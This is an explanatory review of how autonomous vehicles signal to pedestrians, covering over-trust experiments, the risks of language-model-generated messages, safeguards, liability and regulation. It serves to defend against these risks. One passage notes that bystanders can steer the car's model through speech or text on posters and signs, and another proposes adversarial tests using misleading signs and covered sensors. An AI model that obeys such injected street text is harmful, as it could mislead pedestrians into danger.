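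Showing two languages takes more space or time. Two lines of 17 cm letters, with a suitable gap, are 44 cm high. If the languages alternate instead, each gets 1.3 of the 2.6 seconds available at 30 metres, and a pedestrian may look up while the wrong language is showing.

Polite wording also takes slightly longer. By Bazilinskyy and colleagues' formula, adding "PLEASE" takes about 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels 3.5 metres. It may still be worthwhile in some places. They cite a study by Lanzer and others in which Chinese participants were more likely to comply with polite messages than with dominant ones, while German participants showed no such difference.

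In *From Ambiguous Intentions to Reassuring Yielding*, Wang and Huang (2026) used *li*, the Confucian idea of proper conduct, to interpret cultural expectations in 1,229 Chinese social-media comments about drivers and pedestrians giving way. Of the passages they classified, about 58% concerned rules, boundaries and predictable behaviour, 25% rhythm and adapting to the situation, and 16% courtesy and goodwill. Commenters also described regional differences, such as cars giving way reliably in Hangzhou but not at a small junction in Beijing. The comments suggest that people want a car to put rules before courtesy, although the researchers' search terms, such as "vehicles yielding to people", favoured remarks about rules.

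Wang and Huang propose soft, desaturated colours and a light that pulses in time with the pedestrian's steps. They did not test these ideas on a street. Soft colours may be hard to see in sunlight, and a pulse that follows each person's walk would be harder to learn.

### Tailoring a message or keeping it the same

Wang and Huang also suggest that a car could recognise anxious or hesitant pedestrians, such as older people or children, and respond by stopping further away and showing warmer colours. A language model could also choose simpler words or another language for each person. To do this, the car would have to guess what each person needs without being told.

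Some of these guesses are hardly possible from a camera image. A face or a coat does not show which language someone reads, so software that guessed it would be relying on ethnic stereotypes. Deafness is usually invisible too. A hearing aid three centimetres long, seen from 30 metres by a camera with 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view, is about four pixels long. Even software that detected every hearing aid would miss most people with hearing loss, because only about 20% of those who would benefit from a hearing aid use one, according to Xu and colleagues.

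Age is easier to estimate because a car's sensors can measure height, but when a group is rare, many of the people classified as members can be errors. Suppose 5% of the pedestrians at a crossing are children, and the software recognises 95% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for children. Of 1,000 pedestrians, it would correctly identify about 48 children and mistake about 48 adults for children, so about half of those who received the children's message would be adults.

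The harm from a wrong guess about a pedestrian depends on what the car changes in response. If the software mistakes an adult for a child and the car stops two metres further back and waits a little longer, the adult loses nothing. But if the car switches its message to another language, a wrong guess can make the message unreadable. Guessing also creates a record about a stranger, possibly about their health, and European Union data-protection law gives health data special protection.

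Cars can often help people without classifying them. They can wait longer for someone who is walking slowly, whatever the reason, and speak louder when the street is noisy. Recognising a white cane is different from guessing about someone from their face, because people carry the cane partly to show others that they cannot see well. People could also choose their own settings on a phone or watch, which could vibrate or translate a car's standard message into their language without changing the signal for anyone else. People without such a device would still need the public signal.

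The main reason to keep that public signal the same is that people have to learn it. The US Federal Highway Administration's sign manual, the *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), requires the standard wording wherever a standard word message applies and generally does not allow words to replace a standard symbol. Bazilinskyy and colleagues quote similar international guidance for vehicles, which calls for consistent signals across manufacturers. They also suggest that people could quickly learn a few basic words in a foreign language. Leute and colleagues propose only three messages: the car has detected someone, it will slow down or stop, or it will keep going or speed up.

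Three messages cannot explain an unusual stop, but a pedestrian can learn them and recognise them on any car. While a car is approaching, this seems more useful than an unfamiliar message tailored to her. Brightness, volume and the length of the wait can still vary, because they don't change what the signal means.

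## False messages, over-trust and safeguards

Once pedestrians learn what a standard signal means, they start to rely on it. This saves them time when the signal is right. If the signal is wrong, or if it is right but another vehicle is coming, relying on it can lead them into the path of a vehicle.

### Four ways a message can cause harm

- Misstated plan: the message is wrong from the start. A car in a side street displays "Waiting", but its software plans to pull out as soon as a cyclist has passed.
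- Changed plan: the message was right when it appeared. A car displays "Stopping" for a man at the kerb. He turns to talk to a friend, so the software decides to drive on, and he then steps out without looking again.
- Another danger: the message is true of the car, but the car is not the only vehicle. A car displays "Stopping" and stops, and a motorcycle overtakes it just as the pedestrian walks past its bonnet.
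- Wrong person: someone other than the addressee acts on the message. A car displays "Please go ahead" for an oncoming driver who wants to turn left, and a child waiting to cross reads it too.

Making messages truthful removes only part of the risk. If a vehicle misstates its plan or changes it after signaling, its actions won't match the signal. But even when the vehicle does exactly what it announced, a motorcycle in the next lane can hit someone, or the wrong person can act on the message and get hurt.

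### Stepping out in front of a car that does not stop

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues tested how people react when a light that has always been right is wrong. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 crossed a single-lane street in a simulator at the University of Leeds, a room where they could walk freely and see their own bodies, with the scene projected around them. In each of 50 trials, a car came round a corner at 48 km/h. The researchers had told them that a pulsing light band meant the car was giving way, and that the car would sometimes drive on. For half the participants, the band came on one second before the car braked, and for the other half, one second after.

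In the first 36 trials, the car gave way all 18 times the band lit up, so participants had good reason to rely on it. In the other 18 trials the band stayed dark, and the car drove on in 12 and gave way in six. In the 37th trial, the band lit up when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed and arrived 2.8 seconds later. About 35% of the participants were on the road when it passed. They had started walking as soon as the band lit up, and the car hit some who were more than a metre into the road.

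The researchers excluded seven people from that figure because they often walked out in front of cars that were not giving way. The remaining participants had almost never done so while the band was dark, so the light probably led them to step into the road. The figure is not a forecast of collisions, because the simulated car had no emergency braking and made no sound.

A light that works correctly can also produce this situation. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car may correctly signal that it will stop for another pedestrian or at a zebra crossing further along. Someone standing nearer then sees the light come on and the car keep moving, as in the 37th trial.

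The participants in an earlier experiment were more cautious. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019), 18 people aged 18 to 80 each met a car 12 times in virtual reality. A green walking figure on the car's display meant it would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would drive on. For nine participants, the display was wrong once, in the ninth trial. All nine waited, even those whose car showed the hand but stopped.

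The two results are compatible. Holländer and colleagues alternated between the two possible errors, so only four or five people saw the dangerous one, in which the car displayed a walking figure but did not stop. If each of them had a 35% chance of stepping out, there was a 12% to 18% chance that none would. The car in Holländer's study was also slower. It appeared 39 metres away at 30 km/h, which gave people 4.7 seconds to notice that it was not braking.

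Only two of the nine people who saw the wrong display said afterwards that the car had not behaved as expected, and nobody reported an error to the experimenter. An operator that relies on complaints to find false messages may therefore miss most of them.

### The effect of a false light on willingness to cross

A false light can influence pedestrians even when they don't step into the road. In *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022) showed 149 people online videos of an automated car or bus approaching at 30 km/h. The vehicle had no light band, a steady one or a pulsing one, and participants had learned that pulsing meant it was giving way. Each video ended with the vehicle 11 metres away, either still travelling at 30 km/h or slowed to 2 km/h. Participants then rated their willingness to cross on a scale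 of 1 to 7.

| Vehicle and movement | No light | Steady light | Pulsing light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, braking | 3.96 | 4.17 | 5.75 |
| Car, driving on | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |
| Bus, braking | 3.78 | 4.17 | 5.67 |
| Bus, driving on | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.54 |

Compared with no light, the pulsing light raised people's willingness to cross by 1.8 points when the car braked and by 1.7 points when it did not. For the bus, the increase was 1.9 points in both cases. A false light thus had about as much influence as a true one. People also considered the vehicle's movement, since they were less willing to cross in front of a car with a false light (3.55) than in front of a braking car with no light (3.96). They seem to have added the two cues together instead of using the movement to check the light.

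The false light also made people feel safer. When the vehicle drove on, perceived safety rose from 2.37 without a light to 3.58 for the car and 3.73 for the bus. For the car, however, most of this increase also appeared with a steady light that showed only that the car was driving itself (3.17). The difference between the two lights was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

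Videos probably exaggerate the light's influence, because braking is hard to see on a small screen. Lau and colleagues excluded 29 people who had not noticed changes in the vehicle's movement or were unsure about them. They contrast their result with a study by Dey and others, in which people who met a real car relied mainly on its movement when the light contradicted it. But the Leeds participants saw a life-size car and could walk, and about a third of them still followed the light. A better view of the car therefore probably reduces over-trust without eliminating it.

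The Leeds experiment and the video study both used lights rather than text. Lau and colleagues cite a study by Lee and others in which participants behaved less carefully towards an automated vehicle with a text display.

### How far trust recovers after a failure

In the Leeds experiment, average trust fell to about 2 out of 10 in the failure trials, and perceived risk rose to about 8. Both ratings recovered as soon as the light worked correctly again, but not always completely. Participants whose light had come on before the car braked reported lower trust over the next 12 trials than in the 12 before the failure, and they stepped out later. For those whose light had come on late, the change in trust was not statistically significant.

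The band failed again in the last trial. This time some people in the late-light group were on the road when the car passed, but nobody in the early-light group was. The researchers had expected the opposite, because an early light invites people to cross before they can see any braking. They suggest that the early-light group had learned to wait and check whether the car slowed down. The late light gave the other group less time to learn this.

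Trust recovered by the next trial in Holländer and colleagues' experiment. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024) found that people's crossing behaviour recovered quickly after a car failed to yield, though their trust took longer. Quick recovery does little harm after an isolated error, but if every car in a fleet has the same software fault, pedestrians may be just as willing to cross when the next failure happens, even if they still have doubts.

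People can also trust external interfaces before they have any experience with them. In Holländer and colleagues' study, trust was high from the first trial, although the researchers had expected it to start low and grow. Of Ye and colleagues' participants on the multi-lane road, 72% trusted external interfaces to improve safety, but only 38% said they understood them or had come across them before.

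### What generated language adds

A language model can make the same errors as a light and several others, such as inventing information. Dong and colleagues warn that a model may infer an intention that does not exist, for example by mistaking an ordinary lane change for an emergency manoeuvre. An invented detail in a message can be dangerous even if the car behaves as planned. If a car stopped at a red light displays "Waiting for the cyclist" when there is no cyclist, a pedestrian may spend time looking for one and may also expect the car to stay until a cyclist has passed.

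A sentence can also sound just as confident when the evidence behind it is weak. "The road is clear" reads the same whether the sensors have a full view or a lorry blocks half of it. The Tongji system discards any interpretation of another person's intentions that has a confidence below 0.7, but the published design does not describe a similar check on the finished message. Even if the confidence values were accurate, three in ten interpretations that scored exactly 0.7 would be wrong. Dong and colleagues describe the threshold as a way to reduce ambiguity, not as a complete safeguard.

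A model may also express the same plan in different words. One car might display "Stopping", another "I'm letting you pass" and a third "Take your time". Pedestrians could reasonably think these messages mean different things, perhaps that only the third car will wait for someone who walks slowly. The Tongji design encourages this variation because the model adapts its tone to a person's apparent anxiety or hesitation. The design also calls for further training on past conversations, so the wording could drift from what the developers tested.

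Finally, people outside the car can influence the model's input. A system that processes speech may pick up a joke, a lie or a remark meant for someone else, and a vision-language model may process the words on a poster, a T-shirt or a handwritten sign. In the Tongji design, what another road user says about the purpose of their trip, such as an emergency, counts for more than their driving style or current action, even though the car usually cannot verify such a statement.

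Developers can limit the damage by having the car treat all words from outside as information about the scene and never as commands. The car could respond to what someone says by becoming more cautious, for example by waiting longer, but it should need evidence from its own sensors before becoming less cautious. It should never repeat text from the street on its display, and developers should not train it on unreviewed conversations.

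### A small error rate in a large fleet

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for generated messages on public roads, so the following figures are purely hypothetical. Suppose a fleet provides 500,000 rides a week, each ride involves five messages, and one message in 10,000 is false:

500,000 × 5 × 1/10,000 = 250 false messages a week

Most of these would probably do no harm, because nobody would be about to act on them. If one in ten reached someone deciding whether to cross, that would be 25 a week. If 35% of those people stepped out, as in the Leeds experiment, about nine people a week would do so, and the car's emergency braking would have to prevent injuries.

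At this error rate, pedestrians would rarely learn from experience that messages can be wrong. Someone who saw ten messages a day would see a false one about every 1,000 days. The Leeds participants had seen only 18 correct signals in the main trials before the first failure. Greater reliability means fewer false messages, but it may make people more likely to act on each one that remains.

To get below one false message a week, the fleet would need an error rate under one in 2.5 million. If a test of *n* messages finds no errors, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below roughly 3/*n*. To show that they had met this target, the developers would therefore have to check 7.5 million messages, as many as the fleet displays in three weeks, without finding an error. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take only 30,000 error-free messages. The formula assumes that errors are independent,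 but real ones may cluster at one confusing junction or after one software update.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The table compares six safeguards against the four harms. The entries are judgements based on how each safeguard works, since no experiment seems to have compared the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Misstated plan | Changed plan | Another danger | Wrong person | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
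| Announce only committed plans | Helps | Helps partly | No help | No help | Later messages |
| Restrict the vocabulary | Helps partly | No help | Helps partly | Helps partly | Unusual events go unexplained |
| Check the sentence against the trajectory | Helps | Helps if repeated | No help | No help | Delay and blocked true messages |
| Describe the vehicle | No help | No help | Helps partly | Helps partly | Less clear advice |
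| Withdraw the message visibly | Helps if the car detects the error | Helps partly | No help | No help | Another signal to learn |
| Fall back to a fixed signal | Helps partly | No help | No help | No help | No reason given |

A committed plan is one that the software will change only if safety requires it. Basing the message on this plan prevents the model from guessing what the car will do. Commitment matters most for stopping, because a car that announces "Stopping" and then drives on may hit someone. Braking after announcing "Going" usually does the pedestrian no harm. The software also has to check that the car can physically stop in time. From 30 km/h, a car that can brake at 7 m/s² needs about five metres to stop. On ice, where it may brake at only 1 m/s², it needs about 35 metres and should not announce a stop for someone 30 metres away. The display has to stay blank until the plan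 is firm, which delays the message.

Restricting the vocabulary prevents most invented details and makes the wording consistent. Developers can also leave out words that claim too much, such as "safe" and "clear", and words that anyone could think are addressed to them, such as "you". But the software can still choose the wrong sentence, and, as with templates, the permitted sentences may not cover an unusual event.

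A trajectory check compares the sentence with the path and speed that the car has planned. Each sentence needs a condition that software can test. For "Stopping", the condition could be

*v*(*T*) = 0 and *s*(*t*) < *s*꜀ for every *t* from 0 to *T*

where *T* is the end of the plan, *v* is the car's speed, *s* is the distance it has travelled and *s*꜀ is its distance from the pedestrian's path. In other words, the car must come to a halt before it reaches her path. The software has to repeat the test whenever the plan changes. This is straightforward for a fixed list of sentences, but a freely composed sentence needs a second model to interpret it, which adds delay and can itself be wrong.

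A sentence can also pass the check and still mislead. "Slowing down" is true whenever the car's speed falls, even if the car is about to turn across the pedestrian's path. "Please go ahead" is harder to check. A pedestrian walking at 1.25 metres per second needs 5.6 seconds to cross a seven-metre street, so if the plan covers only the next four seconds, the software cannot use it to confirm that the car will stay out of her way. The software would also have to check a reason such as "for the cyclist" against the planner's records.

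The check also blocks some true messages. In the hypothetical fleet, a check that catches 95% of false messages would reduce them from 250 to about 12 a week. If it also rejects 1% of true messages, the fleet would lose about 25,000 of them a week, roughly 100 for each false message it stops. That may be acceptable if the only consequence is a plainer signal.

A description such as "I'm stopping" leaves the decision with the road user, makes no claim about traffic in the next lane and remains true whoever reads it. But people may still treat it as an invitation. In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?*, participants repeatedly mistook a state signal for an intention to yield when it came on as the car slowed. A description can also leave people less certain what to do, as Bazilinskyy and colleagues found with "STOPPING".

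When a plan changes, the car needs a separate signal that the earlier message no longer applies, because a dark display could mean that the car is about to go, that its message has ended or that the display is broken. Pedestrians then need time to react. In the Leeds experiment, the people who stepped back from the kerb began to do so almost two seconds after the false light came on, when the car was about 13 metres away. A car that can still stop safely should therefore make the announced stop, even if the reason for it has gone. A stationary car should withdraw "Waiting", check that nobody has started to cross, and only then move. This delays the car at every change of plan and may annoy the drivers behind.

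Frequent corrections also create problems. *Assessing the impact of risk-warning eHMI information content* (2025) compared warnings with different numbers of risk levels. Participants generally liked the version with three levels, but rapid signal changes caused problems, and a version with one low level performed about as well. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), vehicles projected their intended paths onto the ground. The projections raised trust overall, but trust dropped while vehicles were changing what they were doing, and nine participants struggled to interpret the projections quickly. Some thought more practice would help.

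A fixed signal can take over when the language model is too slow or its sentence fails the check. A simple rule should trigger this signal from the vehicle's plan, without involving the language model. A better design would show the fixed signal all the time and add text only when there is something useful to explain. If the text fails, pedestrians lose the explanation but keep a signal they know. However, this happens mainly in unusual situations, where they most need the explanation. The fixed signal also cannot correct a bad plan or a sensor error, because it comes from the same driving software.

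Xia and colleagues included a direct warning about another vehicle in their tests: "Please watch out for a vehicle approaching from your left blind spot." If cars often gave such warnings, people might take the absence of one to mean that the road was clear, even when the car had failed to detect another vehicle. None of the six safeguards deals well with this danger.

Teaching pedestrians about these limits would help somewhat. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend explaining that a signal may be meant for someone else, and Tran and colleagues mention a proposal to teach people to detect malfunctions. But the Leeds participants knew that the car sometimes drove on, and about a third still followed the light. Education would also fail to reach many visitors and young children.

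### Who answers for "please go ahead"

Suppose a car displays "Please go ahead", a pedestrian steps out and a vehicle injures her. The car's operator, the developer of the driving system, the supplier of the language model, another driver and the pedestrian herself could each be responsible, depending partly on the country's law and partly on how the message caused the harm.

If a car hits a pedestrian because its message misstated its plan, the case against the companies behind the car is strong. The operator, the developer and the model's supplier can divide the cost among themselves by contract, but it would be unreasonable to expect the injured person to find out which component failed. If the plan changed after the message was given, the case depends mainly on whether the car could still have stopped as planned or withdrawn the message in time.

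The case is harder if a motorcycle in the next lane hits her. The motorcyclist may be at fault, but the message may also have encouraged her to cross. Human drivers create the same problem when they wave someone on. Some American courts have held that a driver who waves only gives up their own priority, while others have let a jury decide whether the person could reasonably take the wave as an assurance that the road was clear. An operator would find it harder than a driver to dismiss "Please go ahead" as a spontaneous courtesy, because a company chose to let its cars display such messages and equipped them with sensors facing in every direction. If the wrong person acts on the message, liability depends largely on whether they could tell from the display that it was meant for someone else.

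The experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues makes it foreseeable that some pedestrians will follow a false light. A company that knows that about a third of people may do so has good reason to design for them, even if a court also assigns some of the blame to the pedestrian. The researchers call it "misuse" when someone enters the road by following the signal uncritically, which can seem to support an operator who argues that the pedestrian should have checked the road. But they had told their participants that the light meant the car was giving way, so those who stepped out were acting on what they had been taught.

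Investigators can settle these questions only if the car records its plan at each moment, the exact message, when the message appeared and disappeared, the version of the model and the road users the car had detected. Without the earlier plans, they could not tell whether the message misstated the plan or the plan changed afterwards. An explanation that a language model writes after the accident cannot replace these records.

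## What operators use and what the rules allow

Operators have so far avoided the risks of generated language by not using it to communicate with people outside the vehicle. Autonomous vehicles give these people only a few fixed, mostly wordless signals, and the binding rules mainly cover lamps.

### Many ideas, few products

In their 2026 review, Tran and colleagues showed that only some of the many proposed ideas reach the road. In July 2025 they searched four databases and found 2,400 documents. They kept 512 after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, then added 108 from the reference lists of earlier reviews. The first author classified all 620 publications by hand. The team also searched for signals from 47 companies and collected the rules and standards that the publications mentioned.

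Tran and colleagues describe a funnel in which researchers study many kinds of signal, operators deploy fewer, and regulations cover fewer still. Lights appear in 163 of the reviewed publications and displays in 153, followed by eyes and other human features (47), sound (44) and projections (37). Manufacturers' concept cars are just as varied. Audi proposed a laser that would write "Stop!" for pedestrians, and Jaguar gave a vehicle a pair of eyes. The review lists 29 such concepts for passenger cars but only ten deployments, which mostly use lights, simple displays and basic sounds. Regulations chiefly cover lamps, their colours and a few safety-critical indicators.

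Many of the rules are older than autonomous vehicles, so they don't show that regulators compared text, eyes and light bands and chose light. The search covered only English-language publications and relied on research papers to find the rules, so it may have missed signals in China and rules that no researcher had cited. Only ten of the publications studied places where autonomous vehicles were already driving, so there is little evidence that the designs operators use and the rules allow are the best ones.

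### From Google's patent to Waymo's roof

Google applied for its patent on pedestrian notifications on 3 December 2013 and received it on 10 February 2015 (the review incorrectly gives the year as 2025). In the patent, the car detects a person who is about to cross, chooses a response and announces it. Most later designs follow this sequence.

Waymo, which now owns the patent, took years to use the idea. Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) describes Ford test cars with a blinking screen above the windshield and the start-up Drive.ai's vans in Dallas, which displayed English text on their sides. Waymo's cars had no special signals at the time.

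The dome that houses the lidar on the roof of Waymo's cars also contains LEDs that people can see from every side, in sunlight and at night. Waymo began using the LEDs in 2020 to help riders find the right car, and later used them to address pedestrians too. Ryan Powell, Waymo's head of user experience, explained why in a talk, Institute of Design's *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo* (2025). Waymo prefers to signal through movement. At a four-way stop, for example, its cars edge forward to show that they are about to take their turn. But pedestrians in San Francisco told the company's researchers that they were unsure what a car would do when it had stopped or was stopping, because it then gave them little or no movement to read.

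The table combines descriptions of the signals from Powell, Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023), a Waymo blog post (2023) about spoken alerts, and TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions*.

| Signal | Trigger | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two letters on the dome | The car is picking up a rider | This is your car |
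| Boarding icon on the dome | A rider is getting in or out | A door may open |
| Moving grey and white rectangles | The car is giving way to a pedestrian | The car is yielding |
| Yellow pedestrian symbol | Someone is crossing the road | A person is crossing |
| Spoken alert | Someone is blocking a stopped car, or the car has to take another route | The car is trying to get moving, or you are in its intended path |

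The letters are the only text that varies freely, and riders choose them in the app. Everything else comes from a set that Waymo's designers prepared.

Even a small set of signals can be read in different ways. TechSpot describes the rectangles as a sign that the car intends to yield, which would make them a status message. Powell described a signal on the front of the dome, apparently the same one, that appears when a Waymo is already standing at a stop sign. He said it should tell pedestrians that the car has seen them and that it is okay to cross. Telling them it is okay to cross comes close to the kind of instruction many researchers advise against, although a car that is already stationary is unlikely to signal a stop and then fail to make it.

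Powell said Waymo had tested several designs with people and studied street recordings to see how the signal affected their behaviour. He gave no results and said the company had by no means "solved" the problem. Waymo could produce much stronger evidence than any laboratory by turning the signal off at a random half of its stops and comparing how long pedestrians hesitate, how often they step back and how often the car has to brake again.

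When a Waymo car slows for a cyclist, the screen inside can show passengers that it is yielding to the cyclist, but pedestrians do not get this explanation. A fixed phrase can therefore give the reason for some stops, and Waymo's software already supplies the information needed to display it. On the roof, the same words would also have to be legible to people outside, make clear whom they address, and appear at the right time. A passenger's screen avoids these problems.

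### Mercedes-Benz, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

Mercedes-Benz's turquoise marker lights show only that the automated system is driving. In December 2023 the company announced approvals for the lights on test cars in California and production cars in Nevada. The system requires a person in the driver's seat who can take over, so these cars are not autonomous vehicles in the strict sense. The lights may help a police officer understand why the driver is not watching the road.

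Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses coloured lights and ordinary turn indicators, according to Tran and colleagues. Nobody has to learn what the indicators mean, but they only show that the vehicle will turn, not that it will stop.

The Chinese operators Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai appear to rely mainly on their vehicles' movement. Tran and colleagues found no public documentation of a dedicated external interface in wide use on either fleet. WeRide, also Chinese, uses a conventional horn, in keeping with local traffic habits. These fleets show that a company can run a robotaxi service without a light band or text display, but not that pedestrians understand its cars as well as cars with those signals. Testing that would require comparing similar streets with and without the signals, and no operator appears to have published such a comparison.

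Companies have also tried more expressive signals. Drive.ai and the French shuttle maker Navya experimented with text, symbols and emoji, and some delivery robots have eyes. All of these use content prepared in advance. No operator appears to have announced a system that composes speech or text for people outside the vehicle. The nearest equivalent on the road is an employee who speaks through the car from a remote office.

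### Binding rules and advice

Some rules on external signals are binding and others are voluntary. A manufacturer that breaks a binding lamp standard may be unable to sell or operate the vehicle, but may face no direct penalty for ignoring a voluntary standard. The table separates the two kinds and draws mostly on the review by Tran and colleagues, with the German rule added.

| Document | Force | Relevance to an external interface |
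|---|---|---|
| US lamp standard, FMVSS 108 | Binding | Restricts the colour, position, brightness and activation of exterior lamps |
| UN Regulation No. 149 | Binding in countries that apply it | Allows only white symbols in projections on the road |
| German vehicle licensing regulation, StVZO | Binding | Allows only lamps that the law prescribes or permits |
| Singapore's rules for autonomous vehicles (2024) | Binding for trials | Provide for distinctive lighting that shows automated mode |
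| SAE J3134 (2019) | Advice | Describes marker lamps that show automated mode |
| ISO/TR 23049 (2018) and ISO/PAS 23735 (2025) | Advice | Give ergonomic guidance on visual messages |
| Chinese marker-lamp standard (2023 draft) | Draft of a voluntary standard | Specifies marker lamps that show automated mode |

Documents from SAE International, an engineering association, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are compulsory only if a law or contract requires them. The "T" in the Chinese draft's designation, GB/T, means that it too is a recommended standard rather than a compulsory one.

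The binding rules affect colour most. The white-only rule for projections would exclude the green and red zebra crossings that researchers tested on a virtual two-lane street. It does not restrict a symbol's shape, so a white crossing might be allowed even though it also invites people to walk. In the United States, FMVSS 108 forbids additional equipment that impairs the effectiveness of the required lamps. A bright red display beside a brake light could break that rule whatever words it showed.

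The US manual for road signs and signals applies to road authorities, not cars. It still affects how people read a car's display, because they know symbols such as the walking figure from traffic lights.

No binding rule in the table specifies which words a car may display, so a manufacturer could comply with every lamp rule and still choose wording that misleads people about traffic in the next lane. Only research and guidance distinguish status messages such as "Stopping" from instructions such as "Walk". Tran and colleagues found that reviews broadly favour status messages.

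Singapore, SAE and the Chinese draft all focus on a lamp that shows when a vehicle is in automated mode. This signal is the easiest to standardise because it depends on whether a system is on, not on a plan that may change. It also has the weakest evidence of a benefit to pedestrians, as the German Aerospace Center's results with steady lights suggest. The rules are therefore most developed for a signal that may help police and other drivers more than pedestrians.

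### What the first global rules leave open

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is for other countries to write into their own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the UN Regulation covers buses and lorries as well as cars.

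The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer also needs a management system that keeps the vehicle safe in use. But the rules contain no specific provisions on external interfaces. A working paper from May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists external interfaces and remote assistance among the subjects that the first versions do not address. The expert group asked for three more years to work on such subjects, so specific rules could take until 2029.

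Older UN regulations may change sooner. In November 2025, experts reviewing them for automated driving proposed splitting the amendments between the June and November 2026 sessions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025).

Despite the gap in the global rules, a sound safety case would still have to cover any display message that could lead someone to step in front of the vehicle. But without common criteria, one authority might ask for an experiment with hundreds of people, while another might accept a written explanation.

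California also relies on a safety case. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for commercial operation, requires evidence on several subjects, including "artificial intelligence safety", which would reasonably cover a language model that addresses pedestrians. The manufacturer must also certify that its vehicles meet the federal standards, including the one for lamps, or have an exemption. For driverless cars, the rules require a visual indicator inside the cabin that shows when the automated system is on, but the same list does not require one on the outside.

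California's recording rule has a similar gap. A car must store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. The rule does not expressly cover the message on the car's external display, which investigators would also need.

### How an authority could test unknown wording

Lamp rules can apply to a display even if nobody knows what it will show. An inspector can measure its brightness, colours and letter height, and can confirm that it never flashes like a turn indicator, but needs a different test for the words.

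If the list of messages is fixed, an authority can test every message on people. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2022) developed a preliminary laboratory procedure that could serve as a model. The procedure used 30 participants and videos overlaid with six kinds of signal, including a light bar, eyes, text about yielding, and "WALK" and "DON'T WALK" symbols.

Thirty people would be too few for a strict approval test. Suppose an authority wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of people take a message to mean the opposite of what it should. If the true share were 5%, the probability that *n* people would all avoid the mistake is

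0.95ⁿ

This falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so the authority would need 59 people, none of whom made such a mistake. If 30 people made none, the true share could still be as high as 9.5%.

Five templates and six insertions can produce 30 messages. Testing each message with 59 people would take 1,770 answers, which is feasible because each person could judge all 30 in one session. A language model that writes freely has no complete list of messages to test, but the authority could draw 300 of its sentences at random from simulated scenes. If none were misleading, the authority could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the sentences the model writes in such scenes are misleading. But checking each of the 300 with 59 people would take 17,700 answers, and a new version of the model could make the results obsolete.

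According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance on the UN rules also calls for test participants who reflect the broad range of behaviour and characteristics found where the vehicle will operate, and encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants. For a text display, this would mean including people who do not read the local language well and people with poor sight. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, and it cannot create new obligations.

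Approving the software that checks each message may be more practical than approving the model that writes it. The manufacturer would specify the permitted words, the maximum length and delay, and the conditions the vehicle's plan must meet for each statement. The authority could then try to get a bad sentence past the checker by changing the plan at the last moment, covering a sensor or placing a misleading sign in the scene. The draft UN guidance would suit this method because it allows assessors to choose scenarios based on the safety case and run them in simulation, even outside the conditions the vehicle is designed for.

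The approval would have to specify a particular version of the model and the checker. California already requires a permit modification for seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, according to Inside Global Tech. If a new language model required one too, the manufacturer of an ordinary robotaxi would have to drive another 25,000 test miles and update its safety case. This would be expensive, and the test miles would probably cover too few messages to reveal rare errors.

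Tran and colleagues suggest that approval would be easier if standards defined a basic signal for every vehicle and manufacturers could add others for particular places or people. They compare this with turn indicators, where the rules fix the colour and flash rate but manufacturers choose between a simple bulb and a sweeping strip of LEDs. In a language-based interface, the basic signal would be fully tested with people, and generated text would only add to it. The comparison is imperfect, because a sweeping strip still means "turning", while an added sentence can change what people believe the vehicle will do.

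### Who speaks to police and emergency crews

When an autonomous vehicle blocks a fire engine, the crew need someone who can answer questions and move the vehicle, and California requires this to be a person. Section 38751 of its Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to vehicles without a human operator on board. It requires a two-way voice device that connects emergency officials near the vehicle to a "remote human operator" within 30 seconds. The company must also staff a telephone line that answers within the same time. The remote operator must know the vehicle's situation and be able to immobilise it, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs.

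A language model could transcribe or translate such a conversation, but it could not replace the operator. Commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more need a voice device only if they carry passengers, but their operators still need the telephone line.

Waymo had a similar arrangement before the law took effect. According to Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), its cars pull over when they detect a police vehicle with flashing lights behind them. Remote employees can then lower the windows, unlock the doors, talk to the officer and confirm that the car will stay where it is. An officer can also start a call by pressing a button on the steering wheel, or reach the hotline by scanning a code on a front side window. If talking is not enough, Waymo sends staff to the scene.

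A 30-second wait for a remote operator may be acceptable at a traffic stop, but a car travelling at 30 km/h covers 250 metres in that time. A remote operator therefore cannot replace an external interface for someone about to cross. The operator can help pedestrians only when the vehicle is stationary, for instance when it has stopped across a pavement.

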